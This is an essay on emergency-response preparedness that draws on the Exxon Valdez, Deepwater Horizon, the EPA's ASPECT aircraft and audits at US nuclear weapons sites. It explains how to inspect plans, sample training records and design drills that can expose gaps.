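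The errors are weaker evidence of what BP could do, since someone could have corrected every name and deleted every walrus in an afternoon and the oil would still have flowed. PEER also pointed to BP's assurance that enough people and equipment to handle even the worst case would deploy within hours. Staff of the national commission on the disaster, quoted in Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010), found that BP had only one available and tested way to stop a deepwater blowout, drilling a relief well, which takes months. The regulator had at most four or five employees in Houston to oversee BP's efforts. To discover that BP had no quick, tested way to close the well, a reviewer would have had to ask how BP would close it and where it had done so before.

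### Quiet years at Valdez

Budgets tend to shrink when nothing goes wrong, because a response team has few visible results to show after a year without an emergency. The best-documented example is Valdez, where the Alyeska Pipeline Service Company, a consortium of oil companies, ran the terminal and was the first responder to spills from tankers that loaded there. A shipping company such as Exxon therefore depended on people it did not employ.

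In 1977, when local fishermen asked whether anyone could control a spill, industry officials told a conference that a 36-member crew could be on the scene within five hours, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). A timeline by NOAA, the federal ocean agency, records that Alyeska disbanded its full-time spill team in 1981 despite the state's complaints and moved the staff to other work. After that, people who normally loaded tankers or treated ballast water would have to stop and respond to any spill.

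Woodle later described how this arrangement improved the terminal's statistics. A dedicated crew had gone out to every sighting of oil, and each sighting was logged as a spill. Once a supervisor had to pull someone off a dock or hold up a tanker to respond, there were fewer responses and so fewer logged spills. The terminal appeared to be getting cleaner, which made a spill team seem less necessary. In a 1984 letter quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1991), he warned Alyeska's president of "serious doubt" that the company could clean up a medium or large spill.

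The absence of a disaster was weaker evidence of safety than it looked. The Alaska Oil Spill Commission (1990) counted more than 8,700 safe tanker passages through Prince William Sound in 12 years. If every voyage carried the same risk, that record is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate as high as about one major spill in 2,900 voyages. At some 725 voyages a year, that would be one every four years on average. Alyeska estimated in 1986 that a spill of 200,000 barrels would occur about once in 241 years.

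In the spring of 1986, the spill crew was cleaning up a spill of 10 to 20 gallons when two ships came in to dock. The crew also had to help dock ships, so the cleanup nearly stopped. This was a better guide to the crew's readiness than a roster, which would not show the conflict unless it also listed what each person would have to stop doing to respond.

The *Exxon Valdez* struck Bligh Reef just after midnight on 24 March 1989. Alyeska's response barge was at the terminal, about 28 miles away, with none of its equipment on board. Crews had used it for a smaller spill in January and taken the gear off for cleaning, and a winter storm had then damaged the bow. Nobody had repaired or reloaded it. Several feet of snow covered much of the equipment in the yard, and the one crew member qualified to operate the forklift had to alternate between it and the crane.

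The table compares the plan with what happened on the day of the grounding. The times come from *Safety Recommendation* (1990), a letter to Alyeska from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the grounding. The planned recovery comes from *The Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (Skinner and Reilly, 1989), a report to the president by the transportation secretary and the head of the EPA.

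| | Alyeska's plan for a 200,000-barrel spill | 24 March 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Loading and preparing the barge | 2.5 hours | 10 hours |
| Towing it to the spill | 2.5 hours | 5 hours |
| Barge at the spill | After 5 hours | After about 15 hours |
| Oil recovered | About half, at once or later | 210 barrels by the first sunset, out of some 258,000 spilled |

Alyeska assumed daylight and summer weather when it set its five-hour response time. The NTSB pointed out that even in those conditions, Alyeska could respond in time only if the barge was already loaded. Anyone could have checked that by going to the dock.

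The ten-hour delay made no material difference. About 10.1 million gallons had escaped within five hours of the grounding, and the board concluded that the spill was too large for the equipment. By sunset the crews had stopped skimming because they had nowhere left to put the oil. Alyeska no longer had the loaded barge or the full-time team, and restoring them would have helped with a smaller spill, but it had never been able to recover half of a 200,000-barrel spill. Restoring everything to its 1980 state would have cost a good deal of money and still not have protected the sound.

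### Promised three times, or left to someone else

A site's records can be accurate but misleading because they leave out others who are counting on the same help. Suppose six plants along a river pay the same contractor a retainer, and the contractor has two crews. Each plant can test its own arrangement and get a good result, but if a flood damages four of the plants on one night, two of them will get nobody. The plants' own files don't show that the crews are overcommitted. The contractor's client list does, and asking a fire chief who else is expecting the truck might also reveal it.

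Double counting can also happen within a single plan. Before the Valdez terminal opened, government reviewers complained that Alyeska had assigned the same 11,000 feet of boom to the tanker berths, to the port and to a third, more distant use. They thought the boom was too short even for the first two.

The opposite fault occurs when everyone leaves a task to somebody else, or when two organisations both expect to lead it. Alyeska's plan put Alyeska in charge of any spill unless a government agency took over. The version of its plan that Exxon sent to the state in 1982 had an Exxon team managing a major spill from an Exxon ship. Alyeska told the NTSB that the two companies had an understanding about this, but it was not in Alyeska's procedures. The state said it had sent Exxon's plans back because nobody required them.

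A good exercise by one company made matters worse because it apparently misled an official about another. In 1988 ARCO Marine, another shipping company, practised taking over a spill from Alyeska, with the Coast Guard and state officials present. ARCO was the only company with a state-approved procedure for the handover. The Coast Guard officer who would oversee the response in 1989 apparently assumed that Exxon and Alyeska would do something similar, but Exxon had not rehearsed a handover.

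Skinner and Reilly found that the plans did not refer to one another or set out a workable chain of command, which caused confusion and delayed the clean-up. Someone could have found this fault only by comparing the plans and checking whether exactly one organisation was responsible for each task.

### The aircraft that takes a week

In the older Valdez and Gulf cases, a disaster revealed the gap. In a current case, an inspector reported on ASPECT, a small EPA aircraft that detects chemicals from the air, without a disaster prompting the report. ASPECT serves as an outside responder for the whole country. When a tank burns, an EPA on-scene coordinator, the official who directs or monitors the federal response, can request a flight to find out what is in the smoke and where it is drifting.

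The aircraft is advertised as able to take off from its base near Dallas within an hour, at any time of day, and start collecting data anywhere in the continental United States within nine hours of a request. Software then searches the readings for 78 chemicals, which should take about five minutes. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Management Alert* (2026), issued in June after a hotline complaint, found that this search now takes about a week. Analysts go through the data by hand because the software no longer works reliably enough.

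By then, most evacuation decisions have long been made. Yet a drill that timed the take-off and flight would have gone well, and a status board could truthfully have listed the aircraft as available. Its thermal cameras and radiation detectors still worked. EPA had not told all of its coordinators about the problem. The programme manager said the others would find out when they requested the aircraft, which is when they have the least time to arrange an alternative.

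The cause is in dispute. The EPA Office of Inspector General reports that the programme manager attributes the problem to chemical sensors that are nearing the end of their useful life and whose faults disrupt the software. Replacing them has been slow, with four years spent on procurement alone. EPA expects to have new sensors working on the aircraft by mid-2027.

In a report by the news organisation Floodlight, republished by Truthout, five people who helped build or run the programme say that EPA is fixing the wrong problem. They say that the old sensors still work but the agency has lost expertise. In 2019 EPA ordered the programme's staff to move to Texas or lose their jobs. Mark Thomas, a scientist who had managed the work for years, retired instead, and other specialists left or took different posts. The original team had written the software and analysed the raw data themselves. Former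 colleagues say that none of the replacements had experience detecting chemicals from the air.

Thomas and the current manager both have a stake in their accounts. Thomas went on to work for a company that develops chemical sensors, and the manager would have to answer for any shortage of expertise. The watchdog's alert cites only that manager on the cause, and EPA did not answer Floodlight's questions. Both accounts could be partly right. As a sensor ages, its readings may get noisier in a way that the people who wrote the software could correct for but their successors can't. One way to find out would be to give some of the former analysts the raw data from a recent flight and time them.

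New instruments should bring back the five-minute result if the fault lies in the old ones, but if it lies in the staffing, EPA will have the same difficulty interpreting the new ones. Some former staff fear that the new sensors will be worse at finding chemicals in an industrial accident. In UA.News' *US Environmental Protection Agency plane cannot quickly detect chemicals*, a summary of a Guardian article, the manufacturer's parent company replies that the new sensors use a different technology and can identify hundreds of substances "after additional analysis". A coordinator would want to know how long that analysis takes.

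The drop in emergency flights was an early sign that people could notice without technical knowledge. According to Truthout, the aircraft flew almost 80 emergency missions in its first two decades, about four a year, but only seven between early 2021 and the autumn of 2026. Former managers say they followed chemical accidents in the news and pressed coordinators to use the aircraft, while their successors waited for a request. A team that flies once a year gets very little practice, and the people who might call on it forget what it can do.

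Something like that seems to have happened after a freight train carrying vinyl chloride derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023. EPA did not ask for the aircraft until two days later. The Independent's *Confusion on sensor plane's abilities delayed response in Ohio train derailment* reports that the coordinator thought it could only detect temperature differences of 20 to 30 degrees, when it can measure differences of less than one degree. Temperature mattered because the officials in charge feared that five tank cars were heating up and might explode. They had the cars blown open and the contents burned, though federal investigators later found that this was unnecessary. The aircraft first flew over the site the day after the burn. EPA says in ABC News' *Whistleblower questions delays and mistakes in way EPA used sensor plane* that icy conditions ruled out a flight on the day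 of the burn.

Robert Kroutil, who wrote the aircraft's software, accused EPA of mishandling the mission. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of EPA Policies, Procedures, and Processes for ASPECT Flight Missions* (2025) found instead that the agency had followed its existing practices, and E&E News' *Watchdog rebuts EPA malpractice claims tied to Ohio train crash* reported that the evidence did not support his allegations. According to International Business Times UK's *Whistleblower Complaints Trigger Federal Probe Into Alleged US EPA Cover-Up*, the Inspector General's office announced further audit and evaluation work on the East Palestine response in October 2026. Even if the 2025 finding is entirely correct, it raises a concern about readiness, because it means that EPA could follow its normal practice and still have a coordinator who did not know what the aircraft was for.

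### Plans that reassure

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke calls plans like Alyeska's "fantasy documents" and explains why organisations keep writing them. His argument starts from the difference between common and rare emergencies. A fire service that attends house fires every week soon learns which parts of its plan are wrong. Nobody has that kind of experience with a tanker spilling its entire cargo into a remote sound, but regulators and the public still want proof that someone can handle it before they let the tankers sail.

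Planners then take something that looks similar and that they do understand, such as a small spill in a calm harbour, and scale it up on paper. The result has quantities, timetables and an organisation chart, as a working plan would. Clarke thinks its main use is to persuade people that the risk is under control so that the activity can go ahead. Besides oil spills, he examined plans for evacuating Long Island after a nuclear accident and for protecting Americans in a nuclear war. He does not think the planners are usually lying, and often they persuade themselves too. The harm is that people stop asking whether anyone could carry out the plan, and whether the activity is worth the risk if nobody can.

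Skinner and Reilly had reached nearly the same view within weeks of the Alaskan spill. They wrote that the plans "had an unreal quality" and arguably encouraged a dangerous complacency, because they lacked realistic worst cases and enough boom and barges.

Clarke's account fits Alyeska's recovery figures and BP's assurance about the worst case fairly well. It does not fit ASPECT, which for years did more or less what EPA said it did. Site managers can't tell from the paperwork alone whether a capability has lapsed or never existed. Training or spare parts can usually restore a lapsed capability. If it never existed, they have to build it, reduce the hazard, or admit that they have no way to respond to it.

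His cases are also mostly failures or plans that nobody has had to use, which makes it easy to call them fantasies. Any plan for a very rare event rests partly on guesswork, and he doesn't say clearly when guesswork becomes fantasy. A reasonable rough test is whether anyone has ever done what the plan describes at that scale and under those conditions. By that test, Alyeska's plan to recover half of a 200,000-barrel spill needed far more evidence than the company gave, even for the summer weather it assumed.

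The usual reply to Clarke is that planning can be worthwhile even when the plan turns out to be wrong. Perry and Lindell, in *Preparedness for Emergency Response* (2003), treat planning as a continuing process in which the written plan is only one product. People who plan together find out who has a boat, whose radios work and whom to call at night, and they can use that knowledge in an emergency nobody foresaw. This is surely right about coordination. If Exxon and Alyeska had worked through a handover together, they would have had to decide who was in charge, even if every number in the scenario was wrong.

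The reply is much weaker where the problem is physical, because responders who know one another still can't deploy boom that nobody has bought. It also holds only if the people who made the plan are the ones who turn up. At Valdez, Exxon took over the response on the second day. Alaska's environment commissioner, Dennis Kelso, later cited testimony that its leaders had not read Alyeska's plan.

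## Inspecting plans, training records and agreements

Reading Alyeska's plan could not have revealed that the response barge was empty. An inspector reads the plan and then checks the people, equipment and agreements it relies on. An inspection costs much less than a drill because nobody has to deploy anything. It can also uncover faults that a drill would miss, such as a contractor who has promised the same crew to six customers.

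### Following one scenario from start to finish

The inspector begins by choosing one credible emergency and describing it in detail. For example, "the hose at the unloading bay bursts at 2 am on a Sunday, with the wind blowing towards the houses" gives a place, a time and a group of people at risk, whereas "a toxic release" is too vague to check. Near misses at the site and accidents at similar plants are good sources of scenarios. The site's managers can object that a scenario is impossible, but they shouldn't choose the scenario themselves, because they will probably pick one they have rehearsed.

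The inspector then works through the emergency minute by minute and lists every task, person, piece of equipment and outside commitment the response needs, including details as small as who has the key to the gate. Each entry needs an owner, a date and proof. The owner is a named person, not a department such as "operations", who must fix the entry if it is wrong. The date is when somebody last confirmed the entry. If any of the three is missing, the inspector has found a fault from the documents alone.

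The table returns to the invented chemical works with the leaking pipe.

| What the response needs | What is on file | What the inspector finds |
|---|---|---|
| The operator calls the emergency number at once | A procedure signed by every operator | The night operator thinks only the supervisor may call, and the supervisor is at home |
| The hazardous-materials team comes from the next town | A signed agreement, four years old | The team's chief expects the site to supply two of the four people for the entry |
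| Six protective suits near the valve | An inventory listing six | Four suits, because a maintenance crew has the other two |
| Someone who knows the pipework briefs the team | The name of an engineer | She moved to another plant in the spring |
| The alarm works in a power cut | A monthly generator check, signed | The generator starts, then stalls when it has to power the alarm |

Every document in the middle column is genuine, and a reviewer who only read them would pass all five. The entries in the right-hand column come from calling people, questioning them and trying the equipment.

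The inspector calls every number on the contact list, preferably out of hours and from the telephone that the night operator would use. A correct number is no help in an emergency at 2 am if it goes to voicemail. Whoever answers should know why a chemical works has their number and what they would do next.

The inspector should also ask the outside responder what it believes it has promised. This should happen without the site's managers in the room and before the responder is shown the plan, because people in a joint meeting tend to agree with whatever is written down. The inspector should ask how many people would come, with what equipment and how soon, whether the answer is the same at night, what the team would refuse to do, and who else is counting on it. Comparing the responder's answers with the plan can be the most useful part of the inspection.

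Inspectors can also ask when the responder's crews last walked round the site, who went, and whether those people still work there. The Los Angeles Times' *LAFD failed to inspect hundreds of hazardous sites, state says* reported in 2015 that the city's fire department had let such visits lapse. A state review found 19 deficiencies in its inspection programme, and the official in charge said that at least several hundred hazardous sites had not had the required inspections. Some of the problems dated back to at least 2011, when an earlier review criticised the programme. The fire chief said he was "disappointed that we lost focus" and promised more staff and stronger leadership.

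The review covered routine regulation, such as leak tests on buried tanks, and did not show that any fire crew had made a mistake in an emergency. Inspectors and engine crews may also be different people. But if nobody from a fire department has visited a site for years, the department's crews have only what the site has sent them, and they can't know whether the site has since moved a tank or blocked a gate. At West, too, nobody had visited the depot to plan for a fire.

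Inspectors need to interview night-shift staff separately. EPA's *Guidance for Conducting Risk Management Program Inspections under Clean Air Act* (2011) has inspectors arrive during normal working hours, when the people who wrote the plan are likely to be in. At about 11 pm on Friday 14 February 2014, radioactive material escaped at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground waste store in New Mexico. Responders could not classify the emergency, so they could not tell which protective actions it required. The site's hazard assessment did not cover a release while the mine was empty, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Recommendation 2014-1 to the Secretary of Energy* (2014). The board, an independent federal body that oversees safety at US nuclear weapons sites, also found that few if any of those sites had scheduled exercises for the evening or night shift.

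EPA inspectors may interview employees in private without management's consent. "You hear this alarm. What do you do?" is a better question than "Have you had the training?", because an employee can answer yes to the second and still not know whom to call.

Finally, the inspector chooses a piece of equipment and has someone start it. If staff choose, they may offer the item they always use, as they did with the boom at Valdez. A generator should run with the alarm and pumps connected, for about as long as the scenario would last. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board found that weapons sites often poorly maintained the equipment supporting their emergency centres, and that some had no established maintenance programme for backup generators and fuel tanks.

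EPA generally lets the lead inspector decide whether to announce a visit. With notice, the right people and records will be available, but the site can also tidy up. A sensible compromise is to announce the date but not the scenario or which files the inspector will want.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

A training certificate shows that someone attended a course and passed any test that day, but not what they remember a year later. An agreement shows that an organisation intended to help when it signed. The person who signed may since have left, and a clause such as "if resources permit" may allow the organisation to decline. A maintenance log shows that someone signed for a check, but the check may not have been done.

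An interview is better evidence than a written procedure of what people will do in an emergency at 2 am, because people act on what they think the procedure is. But an interview shows only what they expect to do. Someone may describe perfectly how to put on a protective suit and still take twice as long to do it as the plan allows.

A demonstration is the strongest evidence available during an inspection, but it shows only that those people could do the requested task with that equipment on that day. If an operator starts the generator, for example, the inspector still does not know whether anyone can close the valve.

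The inspector can call a telephone number to check that it works, and count the suits on the shelf. But for tasks where a delay would let the harm happen, such as closing the valve, the inspector needs to see someone do it. If nobody can demonstrate such a task during the visit, the inspector should record the result as "unknown" and put the task at the top of the list for a drill.

### How many training files to read

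Inspectors rarely read every training file at a large site, so they need to know how likely a sample is to reveal a lapse. If 20% of the records have lapsed, the chance that ten files drawn at random are all current is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. An inspector who reads ten files therefore has about an 89% chance of finding at least one lapse.

If only 5% have lapsed, the same sample of ten has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of including at least one. More often than not, the inspector will see only good files and be satisfied.

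| Share of records that have lapsed | 4 files | 10 files | 30 files | 59 files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 40% | 79% | 95% |
| 10% | 34% | 65% | 96% | Over 99% |
| 20% | 59% | 89% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Ten clean files are weak evidence that the rest are clean, because at the 95% confidence level they are compatible with a lapse rate as high as 26%. Finding a lapse is more informative, since it proves that the site's system let at least one through. The inspector should then read more files.

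The formula assumes a large number of files. If one record in a team of 20 has lapsed, a random sample of ten will miss it half the time, so for a team that small it is better to read all 20. The inspector should also read the file of every person the scenario depends on, and sample only from the rest of the workforce.

Some official samples are much smaller than ten. The Nevada Division of Environmental Protection's *XIIIB. Emergency Response Plan Program* (2012), a checklist for chemical sites, has inspectors select two to four training files, including at least one for someone who is not a responder. An inspector who selects only one non-responder's file therefore checks one to three responders' files. If 20% of responders' records have lapsed, the chance of finding at least one lapsed record is 20% with one file and 49% with three.

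This arithmetic doesn't work if the site chooses the files. Suppose 10 of 50 records have lapsed and the training office picks ten to show the inspector. All ten can come from the 40 good ones, so the chance of finding a lapse may be zero, and the inspector can't calculate it. This can happen without dishonesty, for example if a clerk picks people on the day shift, who are up to date because the instructor also works days. A week's notice has a similar effect if the office uses it to bring the files up to date.

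The remedy is for the inspector to pick names from this month's duty roster with random numbers and ask for those people's training files on the spot. The names should come from the roster because someone who was never trained may have no file. The site probably doesn't hold an outside responder's records, so the inspector has to ask for the responder's own roster and files.

### What auditors found at chemical plants

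Published counts of what inspectors find are rare. In *Robust Emergency Planning and Response* (2019), Dunjó, Barker and Cronin analysed 16 audits carried out between 2010 and 2016 at chemical plants, refineries and explosives sites. All three are consultants at ioMosaic, which conducted the audits, so they have a commercial interest in showing that audits find problems. The auditors sent each site a questionnaire, then inspected the plant, examined records and interviewed staff. The audits covered all 14 parts of OSHA's process safety standard, including emergency planning.

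| Type of finding | All 14 parts | Emergency planning and response |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the OSHA standard | 626 | 44 (7%) |
| Departure from good industry practice | 199 | 18 (9%) |
| Minor or outside the audit's scope | 261 | 42 (16%) |

The three types add up to 1,086 findings, although the paper gives a total of 1,108. Emergency planning accounts for 104 of them, or between six and seven per audit. It had about 7% of the breaches, the same share each of the 14 parts would have if breaches were spread evenly. Equipment maintenance had more than twice as many breaches, and emergency planning had the most findings only in the minor category. These figures support a milder conclusion than that of Dunjó and colleagues, who call emergency planning a key weakness of many safety programmes.

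The main faults were basic. Some plans did not refer to the procedures staff would need, some sites had no training plan for emergency staff, and some of those staff did not know their responsibilities. Auditors also found plant-wide alarms without backup power and poorly marked evacuation routes. None of the main faults the paper lists concerns whether outside responders could do their part, but that may only be because the auditors were checking each site against a standard for sites.

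The consultants chose these 16 audits from a larger number and do not explain how, so the counts can't give a failure rate for the industry. The audits do show that an experienced outsider with a few days on site will usually find a problem.

### Self-assessment at nuclear weapons sites

The evidence from US nuclear weapons sites is more worrying, because these sites had emergency staff, annual exercises and several layers of inspectors. For Recommendation 2014-1, the board's staff read plans, exercise reports and records of corrections, visited sites and watched drills. Most of the reviewed sites assessed their own emergency programmes every year against 15 criteria suggested by the Department of Energy, which owns the sites. Many of these self-assessments missed faults that outsiders then found.

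Pantex, a weapons plant in Texas, held few of the drills it scheduled, but its contractor had not identified problems with the drill programme in its self-assessments. The contractor graded the plant's 2011 exercise "satisfactory" and its 2012 exercise "successful", then changed the grades to "unsatisfactory" and "marginal" after questions from the board. Sandia National Laboratories told the board's staff that it had completed every correction from a 2009 inspection, but the staff found in 2013 that the original problems remained. At Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington state, inspectors found faults in 2013 that the site's tracking system listed as closed.

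The inspections had also lapsed. From 2000, an independent office within the department evaluated each site about every three years and returned the following year to check the corrections. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board thought so highly of the office that the board's own staff reduced their oversight. The department then turned the office into an advisory service that visited only when managers asked, issued no ratings or findings, and stopped tracking corrections. Independent assessments resumed in 2012, but only for severe events such as earthquakes. The board later found that readiness had declined at some sites. It did not show that the lack of inspections caused the decline, though it would at least have made the decline harder to notice.

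The Department of Energy accepted the recommendation in November 2014 but said it would need more than the required year to implement it (Jacobson and Fletcher, 2014, *DOE Accepts DNFSB Recommendation on Emergency Response, But Implementation Will Take Longer*). The department's list of the correspondence, *Recommendation 2014-1, Emergency Preparedness and Response*, has 24 entries between September 2014 and October 2017, including a plan, a revised plan and a new departmental order.

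In a December 2017 letter, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2017) explained that it had closed the recommendation that September because the department's plan would not adequately address the board's concerns. The department had declared some milestones complete because sites intended to follow existing rules, but the faults had developed under those same rules. The board also acknowledged some improvements, though not at every site.

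One member of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board voted against the letter and called the recommendation "ill-fated from the beginning" because it tried to improve preparedness everywhere in a complex of hundreds of facilities. A spokesperson for the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the department's weapons programme, told Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor that the agency had strengthened its policies and that managers were more involved in exercises.

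Later assessments mostly support the board. The Department of Energy's *DOE Emergency Management* (2026) summarises two rounds of them. In the first, published in 2022, the department's independent assessors reviewed 59 findings from the previous nine years at eight sites and judged that the sites had adequately resolved only 29. The second, published in 2024, covered 21 assessments. Most sites were still checking whether they complied with the rules, not how well people and equipment performed, so their statements of readiness "may have been overstated".

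According to the same summary, the rate at which sites closed corrective actions fell from 74% in fiscal year 2023 to 19% in 2024. The department treats this as a decline in performance, but the 74% may overstate how many problems were fixed, because Hanford and Sandia had closed items without fixing them. The department presents it as a strength that about two-thirds of sites had run an exercise on at least one of the threats they ranked highest, but about a third had not.

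Oversight from headquarters was also weak in places. The Department of Energy (2023) found that the headquarters office responsible for its science laboratories did not carry out the assessments its own procedures required, or review the readiness plans the laboratories submitted each year.

Pantex did improve. The board issued a separate recommendation about the plant in 2015, and the Department of Energy now cites the plant as an example for other sites because it designs exercises to test whether earlier corrections worked. The plant's own assessments had not led it to regrade those exercises, though one good case doesn't show that outside pressure always helps.

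An outside inspector may not be independent if the site is a regular customer. When Contra Costa County in California hires a contractor to evaluate a plant after a major chemical accident, it considers any work the contractor has done for the company in the previous three years. Few contractors have the expertise, according to Contra Costa Health's *Independent Investigation / Safety Inspection / Incident Safety Inspection* (2024), so the county does not automatically disqualify those that have done such work.

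### Checklist or scenario

Most official inspections follow a checklist, for good reasons. Two inspectors with the same list will look at roughly the same things, so a regulator can compare sites and track one site over several years. Less experienced inspectors can use a list, and sites can't easily complain of unfair treatment. A list also covers dull items that no single scenario would test. Nevada's inspectors, for example, check whether the site has spare parts for its alarms.

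A high checklist score can hide a serious gap. On Nevada's checklist, coordination with the fire service and other responders counts for 10%, so a site that depends entirely on those responders could fail that whole part and still score 90%. Verification on site counts for half of the marks, but for equipment the inspector records only whether it "appears" to be there, maintained and within safe reach. EPA warns its own inspectors that a checklist is no substitute for understanding the regulations.

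Following a scenario makes such a gap much harder to overlook because each step depends on the one before it. If nobody can brief the hazardous-materials team, the team would be left waiting at the gate, so the inspector cannot just move on to the next item. This method can also reveal that a capability never existed, as at West.

Scenario inspections need someone who knows the hazard well, and their results are difficult to compare. They can also miss problems outside the chosen scenario. In 2012 the Energy Department's inspectors reviewed the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant's readiness for severe events. In February 2014 the site responded badly to a truck fire and then to the night-time release. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board argued that reviews focused on severe events would miss many basic faults that only a broader assessment would find.

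A site that depends on outside responders probably needs both a checklist and a scenario. Its own staff can work through the checklist each year, and an outside inspector can recheck a few of the answers. The inspector should spend most of the visit on one scenario, a different one each time, unannounced. Otherwise the site will tend to fix only the problems that last year's scenario exposed.

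## Designing and running drills that can expose a gap

An inspection usually leaves a list of tasks that nobody could demonstrate. A drill can test whether people can do them, but only if it is possible to fail. Before it starts, the organisers should be able to name a realistic result that would show that the response doesn't work. The goal "Practise coordination with the fire service" doesn't define such a result, because some coordination will take place however badly the drill goes. With the goal "Someone closes the valve within 30 minutes of the start of the leak", the drill fails if the valve is still open after 30 minutes.

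The organisers should also write down how long they expect each step to take. They can then look for a gap in any step that takes much longer. They should investigate just as carefully if the team is much faster than expected, because somebody may have told the team what was coming.

### Choosing what to test

The organisers start with the plan and pick an important claim to test, ideally about an urgent task that nobody has performed recently. In practice, people tend to choose a scenario they already know. Before the toxic cloud of 2016, Atchison's recent exercises had not covered a chemical plant. Five months after it, according to the CSB, the local planning committee replayed the accident in a tabletop exercise. That was worth doing, though the next release may well involve a different plant and chemical.

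A tabletop exercise suits questions of judgement and authority, such as who may order an evacuation, and needs only a room and an afternoon. To test a claim that depends on speed, skill or the condition of equipment, someone has to do the task.

A drill of one task is easy enough to repeat with every shift, but it doesn't test what happens between tasks. The operator may call promptly and the hazardous-materials team may dress quickly, yet in a real emergency the team could wait ten minutes at a locked gate that neither drill included. A drill of the whole response would reveal the locked gate, but a failure near the start can use up the day and leave the later steps untested. If the night operator never makes the call, a controller (a member of the exercise staff who keeps the scenario moving) should record the failure, make the call and time the remaining steps separately.

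### Testing people the site does not employ

A site can test outside responders in several ways, and the cheaper ones leave more unproved.

| Form | What people do | What it can reveal | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Talk through the response together | Two organisations that both expect to lead, or a decision that nobody has the authority to make | Whether anyone can do what they describe |
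| Call-out drill | Answer a call and report who could come, and how soon | Dead numbers, unanswered telephones, too few people at night | Whether those people would arrive |
| Timed arrival | Drive to the gate with the equipment | Slow turnout, a wrong address, a vehicle under repair | Whether they can use the equipment |
| Equipment deployment | Put the equipment to work | Missing parts, poor technique, water too shallow for the boat | How they would work alongside other organisations |
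| Joint exercise | Deploy with other organisations under one command | Radios that don't work together, confusion over who is in charge | Usually, how they would respond at an hour nobody had chosen |

A responder can arrive on time and still be unable to do the job. In CAER's *Coast Guard Drills*, a notice from a local industry group, a Coast Guard officer at Baton Rouge, Louisiana, described full-scale exercises at two riverside sites over two years. Both sites failed. Each time, the spill contractor arrived with its equipment within the time limits but could not get the equipment into the water, a problem that a drill timing only arrival would have missed. The officer advised other sites not to rely on a contractor's assurances at a meeting or tabletop exercise.

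A site has little power to make outside responders take part in drills. It can write drills, including unannounced ones, into a contractor's retainer, and should do so before signing, while it can still choose another contractor. With a public fire service, it can only ask, though offering to pay for the crew's time may help.

Drills can be expensive and take months to plan. A live security test at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, cost between $50,000 and $85,000 in the early 2000s, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004). WorkBoat reported that officials from two federal agencies and the state of Louisiana spent about five months preparing one offshore oil-spill exercise.

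Drills also burden people who take no part in them. While the county's hazardous-materials team is at the chemical works for an exercise, a leak on the other side of the county has to wait. The organisers should ask a neighbouring team to provide cover, and release the crew at once if a real call comes in. Some volunteers need permission to leave work, as at Festus, and an employer who has already granted it for three drills may refuse it for a fourth.

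Practical drills can also injure people, since they may involve boats, heavy equipment and hot protective suits. SecurityInfoWatch's *At Nuclear Site, Improper Procedures Involving Guards with Handguns* reported that a live bullet hit a refrigerator during training at Oak Ridge, the complex that includes Y-12, though nobody was hurt.

### Observers, timing and stopping

Observers should not take part in the response or have a stake in the result. The organisers need an observer wherever an important step ends, such as at the control room, the gate and the valve. An observer who stays beside the commander may see a calm command post and never learn that the crew outside is searching for a missing coupling.

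Participants must also be able to recognise the observers. The US offshore oil and gas regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), reviewed its own exercises in *Government Initiated Unannounced Exercises* (2020). In several large ones, companies mistook BSEE's evaluators for participants, which delayed the response. BSEE suggested vests or badges. Its staff also noticed some "over-coaching" of people who should already have known their jobs. If an adviser prompts the incident commander at every step, the drill mainly tests the adviser, who may be absent in a real emergency.

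Timing starts when the simulated incident starts, and each step should end with something an observer can see. For example, a boom step should end when both ends are anchored, because people can disagree about when a boom is "deployed". Crews should drive at ordinary speed without sirens, because a drill does not justify the added risk of a crash. The drive may then take longer than it would in a real emergency, so observers should record it separately from the other steps.

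Everyone in the drill needs to know a phrase that means "this is now a real emergency", and anyone may use it to stop the drill. The organisers should also set limits for heat, air supply and weather beforehand. In 2019 BSEE postponed the equipment part of one exercise because of weather concerns. Postponing it was presumably sensible, but oil can also spill in bad weather, so the organisers should record that the response in those conditions is still untested.

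### Unannounced oil-spill exercises

In a *no-notice drill*, the people being tested don't know when it will happen. American regulators run these drills on companies that handle oil, and call them government-initiated unannounced exercises. Officials describe an imaginary spill to the company and watch it carry out its response plan. Many companies hire a contractor to supply boom and skimmers (devices that lift oil off the water), so the exercise often tests an outside responder as well. The U.S. Coast Guard (2010) argued that a complete programme "must include exercises that catch responders off-guard".

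The U.S. Coast Guard tests ships and the terminals that load and unload them. *ALCOAST 019/26* (2026), an order to its units, sets quotas for fiscal year 2026 totaling about 140 exercises. The unit at Valdez must run one, but most units must run four, ideally one each quarter, so that companies must show they can respond all year round.

The simulated spill is small, of the kind a site is most likely to have. For most oils, the company must have boom in place within one hour, and skimmers and storage for the recovered oil within two. According to the Baton Rouge officer, the time is counted from when the spill is detected. Equipment standing on the quay does not count, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *ACN 104/18* (2018) told units that they should see it in an operational state. However, the time limits are officially planning criteria rather than performance standards, and a unit may allow extra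 time for the conditions on the day.

Under the U.S. Coast Guard's *ALCOAST 453/24* (2024), a ship that passes an exercise need not take part in another Coast Guard exercise for 36 months, so its owner knows when it will not be tested. Other ships under the same plan also get credit in that port area. If a company fails, a second exercise in the same year does not count towards the Coast Guard unit's quota. This prevents a unit from meeting its quota by testing the same company repeatedly, but it also gives a busy unit less reason to retest a company that failed.

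The programme also does not test whether contractors are overcommitted. The U.S. Coast Guard's *ACN 101/17* (2017) forbade units to run several exercises at once to strain one contractor, because the Coast Guard had no legal authority to do so. A contractor that has promised the same crew to six customers could therefore pass a separate exercise for each.

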